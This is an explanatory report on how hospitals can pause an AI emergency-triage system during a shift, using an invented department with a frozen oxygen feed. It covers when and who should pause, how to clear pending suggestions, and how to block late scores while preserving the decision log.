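# Pausing a clinical AI triage system during a shift while keeping the record of its decisions

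## What an AI triage system does, and what it means to pause it

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it when patients arrive, because patients don't come in order of urgency and there are rarely enough clinicians to see everyone at once. Most departments use a fixed scale. Hospitals in many countries use the Emergency Severity Index, which *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* describes as running from 1 (an immediate threat to life) to 5 (a minor injury or illness).

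Some hospitals now use artificial intelligence to help sort patients. The software takes what staff record about a patient on arrival, estimates how likely the patient is to become seriously ill, and proposes a level on the triage scale. Sometimes someone has to switch it off in the middle of a shift, while the waiting room is full, because a data feed has failed or nurses have noticed levels that make no sense. New patients keep arriving, others are halfway through triage, and the levels that nurses have already entered still determine the order of the queue. The hospital has to end the software's influence quickly and be able to show afterwards exactly what that influence was. Whether the legal duty of human oversight requires such a stop is a separate question.

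### From the front door to the queue

In this invented example, a 67-year-old man walks into an emergency department short of breath. A clerk registers him, which opens an entry for the visit in his electronic health record, the chart that clinicians read and write in. A triage nurse asks what brought him in and takes his vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. A clip on his finger measures oxygen saturation, the share of his blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The nurse has three to five minutes to weigh his complaint, vital signs and medical history together, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*.

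Without AI, the nurse would now choose a level. ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) explains that under the Emergency Severity Index, badly abnormal vital signs point towards level 1 or 2, while the choice between 3, 4 and 5 depends on how much of the department's resources the nurse expects the patient to need. Nurses differ in how they predict this.

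An AI triage system also makes a prediction. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose model takes in age, sex, how the patient arrived, the five vital signs, the main complaint and any active medical problems. From these it calculates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that he will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit him. Thresholds then turn the probabilities into a level. If either of the first two is high enough, the patient gets a 1 or a 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission sorts him into 3, 4 or 5. As a made-up example, suppose the threshold for level 2 is a 10% risk of death in hospital or intensive care. The breathless man has a low oxygen saturation of 88%, and the model puts his risk at 14%, so the software proposes level 2.

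That proposal is the *suggestion*. It appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a few words on which facts about the patient most affected the estimate. The nurse can follow it or choose a different level. Either way, the level the nurse enters is the *confirmed decision*, which goes into the chart and sets the man's place in the queue. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go to the front. Those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track, where staff can treat small problems quickly without a bed. Level 3 patients tend to wait a long time.

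This kind of software never moves a patient by itself. It gives a number to a nurse who has only a few minutes, and the number looks the same whether it came from good or bad data. The software can depend heavily on data feeds. In the nine Shanghai emergency departments in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, the triage system can extract vital signs automatically from the hospital's information system.

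### What changed when three departments switched it on

Taylor and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Levin's, tested the system that Levin's team describes in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). Three emergency departments in one health system in the north-eastern United States introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each introduction with the 180 days after it, covering 174,648 visits (83,404 before and 91,244 after).

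Levin and colleagues report that after nurses began using the tool, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The share at levels 1 and 2 therefore fell from about 27% to 25%. The median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences between the two periods. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the Taylor paper at length, nurses with the tool also got better at identifying patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. The wait for critical care among high-acuity patients fell by more than two hours.

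The study compares the 180 days before each starting date with the 180 days after. These periods fall in opposite halves of the year, so a bad winter can affect one period and not the other. Staggering the three starts helps somewhat, but the Taylor team lists seasonal trends among the study's limits. The team also did not follow patients after they left the department, so the data don't show whether the new sorting improved anyone's health. Staff of two diagnostics companies, Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer, co-wrote the Levin paper.

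*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) used a stronger design, randomising 18,000 adults equally among an AI-supported system and two standard scales. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI than with one of those scales, the Manchester Triage System, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%. Triage mostly changes the order in which patients are seen and where they are sent, so an effect this large is hard to believe until a study elsewhere replicates it.

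The shift in triage levels is probably the most useful finding for a hospital considering pauses. It seems too large to be seasonal. If nurses go back to their old habits when the software is off, they will assign more patients to the slow middle levels and the queue will lengthen, even when pausing is plainly the right decision.

### When the software does the routing

AI triage systems can also answer telephone lines. Cancer patients call a nurse triage line about a symptom or a side effect, or often just to move an appointment. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the institute will put a voice agent on the line at all eight of its sites in North Carolina. During a pilot, the proportion of calls that went straight to a triage nurse fell by almost two-thirds, from 75% to 26% according to *AI Voice Agents Cut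 Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026). The agent, called Sage and built by the company Ellipsis Health, collects intake information from callers and filters out requests that are not clinical.

On the telephone line, the software acts before any nurse does, and a caller whose request the agent takes to be administrative may not reach a nurse directly. In the emergency department, someone who is looking at the patient can still catch a poor suggestion. Yesil chooses a good example of what could go wrong on the telephone line. A slight fever sounds trivial, but in a patient on chemotherapy it can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection. He also points out that a drop in calls to nurses is a measure of workload and does not show that the decisions are safe.

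The two designs need different kinds of stop. When the emergency department's tool is switched off, the nurse is still with the patient and knows the triage scale. Switching off the voice agent means its calls have to go somewhere else. If they went back to the old pattern, nurses would suddenly take nearly three times as many direct calls as the day before (75% of them instead of 26%), perhaps with a rota planned for the lower number.

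### Override, pause and withdrawal

People can say "no" to a triage system at three different scales, and ordinary talk about "switching it off" tends to run them together.

In an *override*, the nurse rejects the system's suggestion for one patient and enters a different triage level, and the system keeps running. Overrides are routine, and they can be wrong. UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts uses a triage tool called KATE, which Becker's Hospital Review's *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals* describes as part of the hospitals' record system. In a story that TechTarget published, a nurse there had not followed KATE, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. One anecdote from a satisfied customer proves little, but the Taylor study also suggests that overrides can be wrong. Nurses who often agreed with the AI did better than the AI alone, and nurses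 who seldom agreed did worse than the AI alone. The researchers caution that the first group may simply have been better nurses who knew when to agree.

A *pause* temporarily stops the AI system for some or all patients, with the intention of restarting it. It suits a fault that affects many patients in the same way. If staff relied on overrides instead, every nurse would have to spot the fault separately in every patient, and a suggestion that is wrong because of a bad reading may look reasonable. During the pause, staff do *hand triage*, sorting patients on the hospital's ordinary scale without the AI.

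*Withdrawal* takes the system out of use permanently, or until somebody approves it again. A hospital might withdraw the system after pausing it, if the fault turns out to be in the model itself. The distinction matters because a charge nurse (the nurse who runs the shift) who believed that pausing the AI meant withdrawing it would probably hesitate too long.

### An invented department at 18:30

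The rest of this report uses an invented emergency department as an example. Its shift starts at 14:00, and 12 patients arrive each hour. At 17:00 the feed that carries oxygen saturation to the AI freezes, and the AI keeps calculating with an old value. The charge nurse pauses the AI at 18:30. By then 54 patients have registered, 36 before the freeze and 18 after it.

| Status at 18:30 (invented example) | Arrived before 17:00 | Arrived after 17:00 | All |
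|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed decision | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| Suggestion awaiting a nurse | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Model still scoring | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Not yet submitted to the model | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 18 | 54 |

Of the 46 confirmed decisions, 41 match the suggestion and 5 are overrides. The other 8 patients are *unfinished cases*, meaning they have registered but no clinician has entered a level for them. All 8 arrived after 17:00, as did 10 of the patients with confirmed decisions. Of those 10, 8 are still in the department and 2 have left.

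Suppose the breathless man from earlier arrives at 17:40, during the freeze, and the stuck value is a healthy 97%. The model never receives his real saturation of 88%. It might then estimate his risk at 6%, under the 10% threshold, and the software would propose level 3 and a long wait. A nurse who looks at him may well see that he is struggling and override the proposal, but she may miss it if he is her eighth patient of the hour. The 10 confirmed decisions are therefore in doubt, but not known to be errors. Some will be right because oxygen hardly mattered for that patient, and others because the nurse caught the problem.

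### Two records, and the trouble with the power switch

After the pause, someone will have to work out which decisions the frozen feed affected, and the chart alone will not be enough. The chart holds what clinicians need to treat the patient, including the confirmed level. The *decision log* is a separate, time-ordered record of the inputs the model received, the model's version, its suggestions, what clinicians did with them, and any stops. In the invented department, the chart contains 46 levels, but only the log shows which 41 match a suggestion and which 5 do not. The log alone also shows that the model received 97% for a man whose chart may well give 88%, if the nurse typed it in from the monitor.

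Medicine has no standard form for such a log. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes one called MedLog, which creates a record each time a model interacts with a person, another algorithm or an automated workflow. Each record has nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The last two cover what happened to the patient after the decision and how the user judged the output.

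A *clean stop* is a halt after which every case has a known status and no record of an earlier decision is missing or changed. It should also leave the department in a safe state, in which the software can no longer influence care unnoticed and patients are still being triaged. Cutting power to the computer that runs the model is a poor way to pause because it does little reliably except prevent new suggestions.

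For the 2 patients whom the model was scoring, the nurse sees an empty box on the screen and can't tell whether the score is late or will never come. Some software resends an unanswered request when the connection comes back, so a score could appear hours later, after a nurse has triaged the patient by hand. The 3 suggestions awaiting a nurse may have already reached the nurses' screens, which run on other computers and still have power. They would stay there and look as sound as any suggestion from earlier in the afternoon, although the model produced all three after the freeze.

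The log itself is at risk too. Computers often hold new records in memory briefly before writing them to permanent storage, a technique called write-behind caching. *A global log for medical AI* lists it among the methods that make MedLog light enough for hospitals with few resources. The technique is sensible in normal operation, but if the power goes off before the records are written, the log loses its newest entries, from the minutes just before the stop.

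Cutting power to the AI doesn't change the levels already in the charts of the 10 patients with doubtful confirmed decisions. The 8 who are still in the department keep the places in the queue that those levels gave them until a person looks at them again.

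## When to pause the system, and who may decide

The charge nurse in the invented department paused the AI at 18:30, ninety minutes after the oxygen feed froze. In that time, 18 patients registered. Whether she was slow depends on what she could have noticed earlier, how sure she had to be before acting, and whether the hospital had told her that the decision was hers.

### Warning signs, fast and slow

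A broken data feed is usually the easiest fault to catch when the data stop arriving altogether, because software can count missing values within minutes. Problems arise if the model treats a missing value as a sign that the patient is well. According to *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (2023), an algorithm that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could rate a patient as low risk because nobody had ordered enough tests. The clinician might then delay those tests, which would make using the algorithm worse than having none.

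A frozen feed is harder to spot because readings keep arriving and look normal. An automatic check could look for repeated readings. Suppose, for illustration, that two patients in a row have the same oxygen reading one time in five. Five readings in a row would then match by chance one time in 625. At 12 arrivals an hour, the check would catch the 17:00 freeze at about 17:25, an hour before the charge nurse did. If patients came at that rate around the clock, it would also raise a false alarm every two or three days. Waiting for seven identical readings would reduce false alarms to about one every two months but delay the warning by ten minutes.

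Faults in clinical software can go unnoticed for years. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues described four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, all in ordinary rule-based software that reminds or warns clinicians. One rule reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. Someone changed the drug's internal code in another system, but the rule kept looking for the old code, and nobody noticed for years that the reminders had tailed off. The team also surveyed chief medical information officers, and 93% of respondents had seen at least one such malfunction. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Wright and other colleagues analysed 68 cases from 14 American sites and found that most came to light through user reports. Relying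 on these reports works for alerts that fire too often but works badly for alerts that have stopped, because people rarely complain about a message they never see.

*Drift* means that the patients change while the model stays the same, and it is usually slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) reports its size in a sepsis prediction model for intensive care. The researchers trained the model on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, it missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 who did not. A nurse on the floor could hardly notice a change of that size, and a charge nurse does not need to stop the system during a shift because of it. The hospital should check for drift in a periodic review, once it knows what happened to the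 patients.

In early 2020, the University of Michigan was using a sepsis alert from Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the university paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, because nurses had reported that there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the spurious alerts to the pandemic, which had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They say the hospital's clinical AI committee decided to switch the model off.

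Wong and colleagues then counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, to check whether the volumes supported what the nurses had reported. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. In the first two weeks, the number of alerts per day hardly changed (921, then 911), because the fall in patient numbers offset a rise in the share of patients with an alert, from 9% to 11%. That share reached 15% in the third week. A hospital that tracked it could have started asking questions about a week before Michigan paused.

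The team did not check whether the alerts were accurate. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the patients who remained were sicker. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the model was faulty, and Michigan had to decide without knowing.

A burst of overrides appears sooner than drift does. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) lists a spike in the override rate as a sign of a failing model, along with falling accuracy and unusual alert volumes. The Council is a coalition of American healthcare organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. But when there are few decisions, a spike can occur by chance. Nurses in the invented department overrode 5 of 46 suggestions, or 11%. If that is their normal rate, three or more overrides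 in ten decisions will happen by chance about 9% of the time. A fault can also leave the override rate unchanged if busy nurses accept the suggestions it distorts.

Reports of harm tend to come late, and often don't mention the AI. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), which draws on a workshop with health systems, developers and regulators, explains that patients and families are often the first to notice harm but mostly can't see that software played a part, and that staff don't always know either. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety-reporting system, so that flagged events go to a clinical reviewer for AI as well as to the usual safety staff. A single report is little evidence that the whole system is at fault, but it is a good reason to open the decision log the same evening.

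Of the reasons to pause, security alerts vary most in how quickly they arrive. A hospital's own monitoring may raise one in minutes, while news from the supplier can take days. For a tampered model or corrupted data, the Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests contracts that oblige the supplier to give any required notice within 72 hours. At 12 arrivals an hour, 864 patients would arrive in that time. Clinicians may not be able to see the effects of tampering in the system's suggestions, so normal-looking output is weak evidence that the system is safe. The case for pausing on suspicion alone is therefore stronger for security alerts than for any other reason.

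### How sure is sure enough

A charge nurse almost never knows that the system is faulty. She has a suspicion, and she can be wrong whichever way she acts. Call the probability of a fault *p*. Let F be the cost per hour of running a faulty system compared with hand triage, and let N be the cost per hour of doing hand triage when the system was in fact fine. If she leaves the system on, she should expect to lose pF an hour. If she pauses it, she should expect to lose (1 − p)N. Pausing is the better choice when

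pF > (1 − p)N, which is the same as p > N / (F + N).

If F is nine times N, the threshold is N / (9N + N), or 10%. She should pause even though the system is probably working.

Weak evidence can be enough to raise the probability of a fault to the 10% threshold. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a fault is present 2% of the time and that a fault produces three or more overrides in ten decisions half the time. Without a fault, that many overrides occur by chance 9% of the time. Once the nurse has seen three or more overrides in ten decisions, the probability of a fault is 0.02 × 0.5 divided by (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.09), or about 10%.

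The formula leaves out the work of dealing with unfinished cases and later restarting the system, which is the same however long the pause lasts. Call that fixed burden K, and suppose that finding out whether there is a fault takes *t* hours. If there is a fault, the hospital will have to do this work eventually anyway, so K counts against pausing only when the system was fine. The threshold becomes (Nt + K) / (Ft + Nt + K). Suppose K is equivalent to half an hour of needless hand triage and F is still nine times N. If a phone call to the IT desk can settle the question in five minutes, the threshold is 44%, and she should usually call first. If finding out will take an hour, the threshold is 14%, and she should usually pause first and investigate afterwards.

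F and N are hard to estimate. The Taylor team credited the triage tool with cutting the median stay by 15.6 minutes, which is one starting point for N. If each of 12 patients an hour stayed that much longer, an hour of needless hand triage would add about three patient-hours in the department. But the study measured what happened when nurses gained the tool, and losing it may be worse. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns of "skill atrophy", meaning that staff who have long relied on a system may no longer do the job as well without it.

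F is even harder to estimate because it depends on which patients arrive. A frozen oxygen reading is dangerous for a breathless patient but irrelevant to one with a sprained ankle. F also depends on how often nurses catch the error, and a hospital can't leave a fault running to find out. A 15-minute delay and a missed emergency can't be measured in the same unit, so somebody has to judge how many such delays are as bad as one missed emergency. But the threshold depends only on the ratio of F to N, and a rough estimate is enough. If the true ratio is half of nine, the basic threshold is 18%, and if it is double, 5%, so in any of these cases a nurse who waits until she is fairly sure has waited too long.

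### Who holds the button

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or halts individual outputs. In systemic oversight, specialists look at many cases together, often over days or weeks, and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance staff enforce the rules and contracts. A triage nurse does real-time oversight, and an informatics lead (the person who runs the hospital's clinical software) mostly does systemic oversight. Both are poorly placed to catch the frozen feed, because a single patient doesn't reveal it and a weekly report comes too late. The charge nurse, who hears from several nurses in the same hour, may be the first person with a fair chance of recognizing the problem.

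In the viewpoint article *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) argues that governance works only if someone has both the information and the authority to act. In most hospitals, different people have the information and the authority.

| Who may pause | What they know | How soon they can act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nurse | The patient in front of them | Seconds | Sees few cases, so false alarms are likely |
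| Charge nurse | Complaints from the whole shift, and the state of the queue | Minutes | Can't easily inspect the data feed |
| Informatics lead | Feeds, model version and decision log | Minutes on duty, longer at night | Doesn't see the waiting room |
| Committee | Evidence from many weeks | Days, unless it calls an urgent meeting | Too slow for a shift |
| Supplier | Faults that recur across its customers | Anything from minutes to days | Doesn't know the local queue, and loses by admitting a fault |
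| Automatic cut-off | Whatever its designers chose to measure | Seconds after the limit | Blind to everything else |

The Health Sector Coordinating Council assigns security and IT operations staff to activate the "kill switch". The chief information security officer is accountable for security and the chief medical officer for clinical safety, while the AI governance committee is only informed. Only informing the committee makes sense, since the Council recommends that it meet monthly, with extra meetings for urgent matters. But that part of the Council's table of roles lists no nurses. In its passage on the credentials that AI systems use, the Council also wants any pause function to require more than one person's approval for high-impact actions.

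Requiring a second approver prevents an intruder from switching off triage support across a hospital group with one stolen password. In the invented department, though, every ten minutes spent looking for a second approver means two more patients sorted on a false oxygen reading. The better compromise is probably to make the rule depend on how widely the pause applies. A charge nurse could pause the system alone for her own department, where her evidence comes from, and a pause across several hospitals could require two people. Any nurse should be able to ask for a pause and get an answer within minutes. Restarting can have stricter requirements than pausing, because it isn't urgent.

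The supplier should have less authority to pause the system than its technical knowledge might suggest. It may well be the first to learn of a fault in the model itself, and a remote cut-off is useful then. But a supplier that switches off the tool without warning at 18:30 does not know how many people are in the waiting room. Ngwu also leaves responsibility for local authorisation and oversight with the hospital, even where the supplier provides the updates and technical documents.

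### What usually stops harmful AI

Records of past incidents suggest that hospitals shouldn't take the authority to pause a system for granted. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor, analyzed incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules mostly fixed in advance. He then dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

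In 972 of these incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. An apology or a later withdrawal didn't count as a stop. In 340 of the 972, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In another 506, nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use a means of stopping it that already existed, and in the remaining 126 the technology to stop it was missing. Perez found no incident in which stopping was impossible in principle. Of the 241 systems that did stop, a technical cut-off inside the system stopped only 32. Companies, agencies, courts and platforms stopped the rest.

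Hospitals should be careful about applying the headline figure to triage tools, because the pattern reverses for physical harm. Among physical-harm incidents in which a stop was absent, 51 lacked the technology and 13 lacked the authority. The split was much closer for systems that assist a human decision, where 34 lacked the authority and 25 lacked the technology. A triage tool belongs in both groups, but few of the physical-harm cases resemble it. The 51 include 15 vehicles, 9 robots, and 18 chatbots and similar systems, most of which were linked to self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez presents this breakdown as exploratory because he had not registered it as a hypothesis beforehand.

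The study has other limits that matter for hospitals. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. One coding rule also favoured the finding about authority, because it treated deepfakes and other harmful generated content as a gap in the law, when a reader could reasonably call many of those cases technical. The database also holds only what people reported publicly. If a charge nurse pauses a triage tool after an hour, before anyone comes to harm, the incident probably never enters the database, so the true share of harmful systems that somebody stops may be higher than 20%.

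### Why people at the button hesitate

The 340 unused stops show that people with the authority to stop a system may not use it. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. There was a marked stop button beside them that anyone could press without permission, but no rider did. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

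A triage system gives its users far less information than that. People also tend to accept a computer's output without checking it properly, which is known as *automation bias*. Joyce and colleagues warn that this weakens the common safeguard of having a professional review what the AI proposes. The hospital is relying on a nurse who has trusted the tool all month to question it. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers may miss an error, or notice it but fail to intervene effectively. They worry most about arrangements that create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

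Fear of blame can also make the charge nurse slower to pause the system. If she pauses a healthy system, the queue grows and everyone knows who did it, whereas the harm from leaving a faulty one running is spread over patients who may never learn that software was involved. Suppose that, in the formula, she privately adds 4N to N for the reproach a needless pause would bring. Her threshold is then 5N / (9N + 5N), or 36%, instead of the 10% that the patients' interests alone would justify. She would leave the system running despite quite strong warnings, without being lazy or careless.

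One option is to automate the decision where a machine can make it well. Nobody's fear of a reprimand delays an automatic stop, and the check for repeated oxygen readings would have paused the system while the charge nurse was still hearing her first complaints. But an automatic stop catches only the faults that its designers foresaw. A designer in 2019 is unlikely to have written a rule for what Covid-19 did to Michigan's alerts, and nurses raised the alarm there. Automatic stops suit measurable faults such as dead or frozen feeds, and people have to catch the rest.

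For those people the better remedy is blame-free pausing, a written promise that nobody will face criticism for a pause made in good faith. With a threshold of 10%, nine out of ten pauses made right at the threshold will turn out to have been needless, so a hospital that demands an explanation for each of them is in effect telling its nurses to use a higher threshold. The hospital should still count needless pauses, because a department that pauses every evening needs a better monitor. It is hard to say how far a written promise changes what a tired nurse does at 18:30, and a manager who sighs at the first false alarm could undo its effect.

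### Settling it before launch

American health systems have begun to deal with these questions earlier. In *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, Bruce (2026) reported in September that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health technology leaders now want the switch designed before a tool launches. Joyce and colleagues had recommended much the same in March. Under their scheme, the team that wants to introduce a tool must first set safety limits, plan how to pause or disable it, prepare a substitute way of working, and name the people who will make the final safety decisions. A separate governance team, if possible with no members in common, then reviews the plan. That separation makes sense for pauses too, since the person who championed a tool may be the most reluctant to turn it off.

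Guidance can't set the limits for a hospital. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's template for responding to AI incidents lists an accuracy drop of more than "X%" as the warning sign for a failing model, and each hospital has to supply the X. Its example is a sepsis model whose sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, falls from 85% to 60%. The model then misses 40 of every 100 true cases instead of 15, and few people would object to switching it off. The useful threshold for sensitivity is somewhere above 60%, and choosing it requires estimating F and N.

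The invented department could fit the whole agreement on a card at the charge nurse's desk. The system stops by itself after seven identical oxygen readings in a row. The charge nurse may pause it for her own department, without anyone's approval, whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is at least one in ten, and she need not justify the pause that night. If the IT desk can check for the suspected fault within five minutes, she calls the desk before pausing.

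Few hospitals seem to have got that far. Bryan Health, one of the systems that Joyce and colleagues describe, has five specialist groups, each with its own 12-question assessment for AI tools the hospital is considering. It is still working out criteria for overseeing the tools once they are running.

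## How the system comes to a halt

When the charge nurse in the invented department pauses the AI at 18:30, the eight unfinished cases are at different stages. The pause has to give each case a known status, and the order of the steps matters. If the software cleared the nurses' screens before the model stopped accepting patients, new suggestions would soon appear on them.

### Clearing the eight cases

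The first step is to stop sending patients to the model. The 3 patients not yet submitted, and everyone who arrives later, get the status "hand triage". The nurse's screen should show this status in words, not just an empty box.

The pause software next sends the model a request to cancel scoring for the 2 patients in progress. It doesn't wait for a reply, because a server that has hung can't respond. "Cancelled" should mean that the hospital will not accept the result, even if the model goes on calculating.

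These two scores have probably stalled. *CDS Hooks*, a standard from the health-data standards organisation HL7 for connecting decision-support software to patient records, recommends that the software answer in about half a second. At that speed, 12 patients an hour would keep the model busy for six seconds an hour, so a pause would rarely interrupt even one score. Two unfinished scores at once suggest a hung server or a blocked network, and stalled scores are the most likely to arrive late.

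The hospital's own record system has to remove the 3 waiting suggestions, because the supplier can't withdraw them. Under CDS Hooks, the record system sends a request when a clinician reaches a certain point in her work, such as opening a chart, and the decision-support software returns its advice as a "card". The software then has no further interaction with the record system. HL7 doesn't specify how long a card stays on the screen, and a clinician can act on one that she ignored earlier.

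Removing the unconfirmed levels is better than leaving them up with a warning, because a nurse who reads "level 3, may be unreliable" could still be influenced by the level. The 46 confirmed levels stay because clinicians entered them and the queue depends on them. The 8 patients still in the department whose levels date from after the freeze get a visible mark, so that someone looks at them again.

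Some screens will not receive the instruction. A tablet that was asleep at 18:30 may still show an old suggestion when it wakes at 19:10. The hospital can program its screens to hide any suggestion after a minute without contact with the server, and it can reject a tap on "accept" if the suggestion predates the pause. Neither measure helps if a nurse read the number at 18:28 and remembers it, so the message to staff should name the patients. "AI triage is off since 18:30, please triage these eight by hand" is much more useful than a notice that the system is unavailable.

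### Stopping at once or letting work finish

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for a robot. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to an orderly stop and then removes power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the robot stops. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, operators may use the first two in an emergency, but category 2 only to change the operating mode. Which stop a machine needs depends on a risk assessment, according to Schneider Electric.

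Cutting power to the model's server resembles category 0. The sequence for the eight patients resembles category 1, because the software that clears the screens and writes the log keeps running until it has finished. A triage version of category 2 would leave the model switched on but unable to show anyone its scores.

The analogy fails because a robot arm soon becomes harmless without power, but a wrong suggestion on a nurse's screen can still cause harm. Category 0, which cuts power immediately, therefore suits a dangerous machine better than a triage system. Category 2, which leaves the power on, works better in a hospital than in a factory. A robot arm with power might move again, whereas a hospital can cut the model's route to the chart and the screens and leave the model running. The informatics lead could then look for the fault by feeding it made-up patients. This is safe only if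 something outside the model controls the route.

A machine can also stand still overnight, while an emergency department has to go on triaging patients from the first minute of the pause.

An orderly stop means something different for a triage system than for a robot. Completing a movement may be the safest way for a robot to stop, but completing the two scores in the invented department would produce two more triage levels based on the stuck oxygen reading. Letting scores finish makes sense if the reason for the pause can't have affected them, as with a planned update. If the fault may have corrupted a score, or nobody knows whether it did, the hospital should withhold that score. This may deprive the nurse of a sound second opinion on a patient she has to assess anyway, but releasing a bad score could send a breathless man to the slow part of the queue.

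The hospital should keep withheld scores in the decision log, marked as never shown, because they may help someone work out when the fault began.

### A score that arrives after the pause

A cancelled score can still arrive. In a critique of a method for coordinating several computers, Kleppmann (2016) describes the general problem. One program gets temporary permission to change a file and then freezes. After the permission expires, a second program gets permission and changes the file. The first program then resumes and overwrites those changes.

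Having the program check its permission just before it writes does not solve the problem, because the program can freeze between the check and the write, or the network can delay a write that was sent on time. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. Waiting a fixed time for delayed writes does not solve the problem either, because nobody can be sure how long the longest delay will be.

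In Kleppmann's solution, the storage system checks each write when it arrives. Each permission to write comes with a higher number than the last. If the storage system has already processed a write numbered 34, it rejects a write numbered 33 that arrives afterward.

In a triage system, the number can stand for a period of operation. If the invented department is in period 7 before the pause, every scoring job that starts in that period is numbered 7. Each result must pass through a gate, a small program between the AI and the hospital's charts and screens that accepts only results with the current number. The pause raises the current number to 8, so the gate then rejects any result numbered 7.

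| Time (invented example) | Event | Number at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 18:29 | The model starts scoring a patient, and the job carries a 7 | 7 |
| 18:30 | The charge nurse pauses the system | 8 |
| 18:36 | A nurse triages the patient by hand and enters level 2 | 8 |
| 18:41 | The stalled job finishes and sends level 3 with its 7 | 8, so the gate rejects the score |

An on/off switch at the gate would also have blocked the score at 18:41. After a restart, though, the switch would be on again, and a score delayed until then would get through. With period numbers, jobs that start after the restart carry an 8, and the gate continues to block any score that carries a 7.

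In Kleppmann's example, a second program has already written to the storage system with the number 34, so the system can compare later writes against it. During a pause, no second program sends an 8. Pausing the AI must therefore include setting the new number at the gate and waiting for confirmation, or the gate will go on accepting 7s. The gate must also check only what comes from the AI, because nurses' entries carry no period number and requiring one would block hand triage.

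FHIR, HL7's standard for reading and changing health records, already includes a related safeguard. A program can specify which version of a record its change is based on, and the server rejects the change if the record has been updated since. This check would block the late score in the table, because the nurse changed the record at 18:36. If she had not yet reached the patient, the record would be unchanged and the late score would be recorded. The hospital therefore needs the version check to protect what nurses have entered and the period number to protect patients whom no nurse has seen yet.

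Hospitals can't assume that a server will perform the version check. HL7 leaves it optional because, it acknowledges, many systems in use don't track versions properly and would be hard to rebuild. GIG Cymru, the Welsh health service, is stricter: where its check applies, a server must refuse any change submitted with an old version number or none. In *Managing resource contention*, a developer posting as dennispatterson (2018) pointed out that CDS Hooks cards had no such check, so a record could change between the suggestion and the clinician's click. A bug report on GitHub describes a FHIR server that skipped the check when several changes arrived together and accepted the outdated ones without an error. A hospital should test its own check by sending an out-of-date score for a made-up patient and confirming that the server rejects it.

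### Messages that arrive twice

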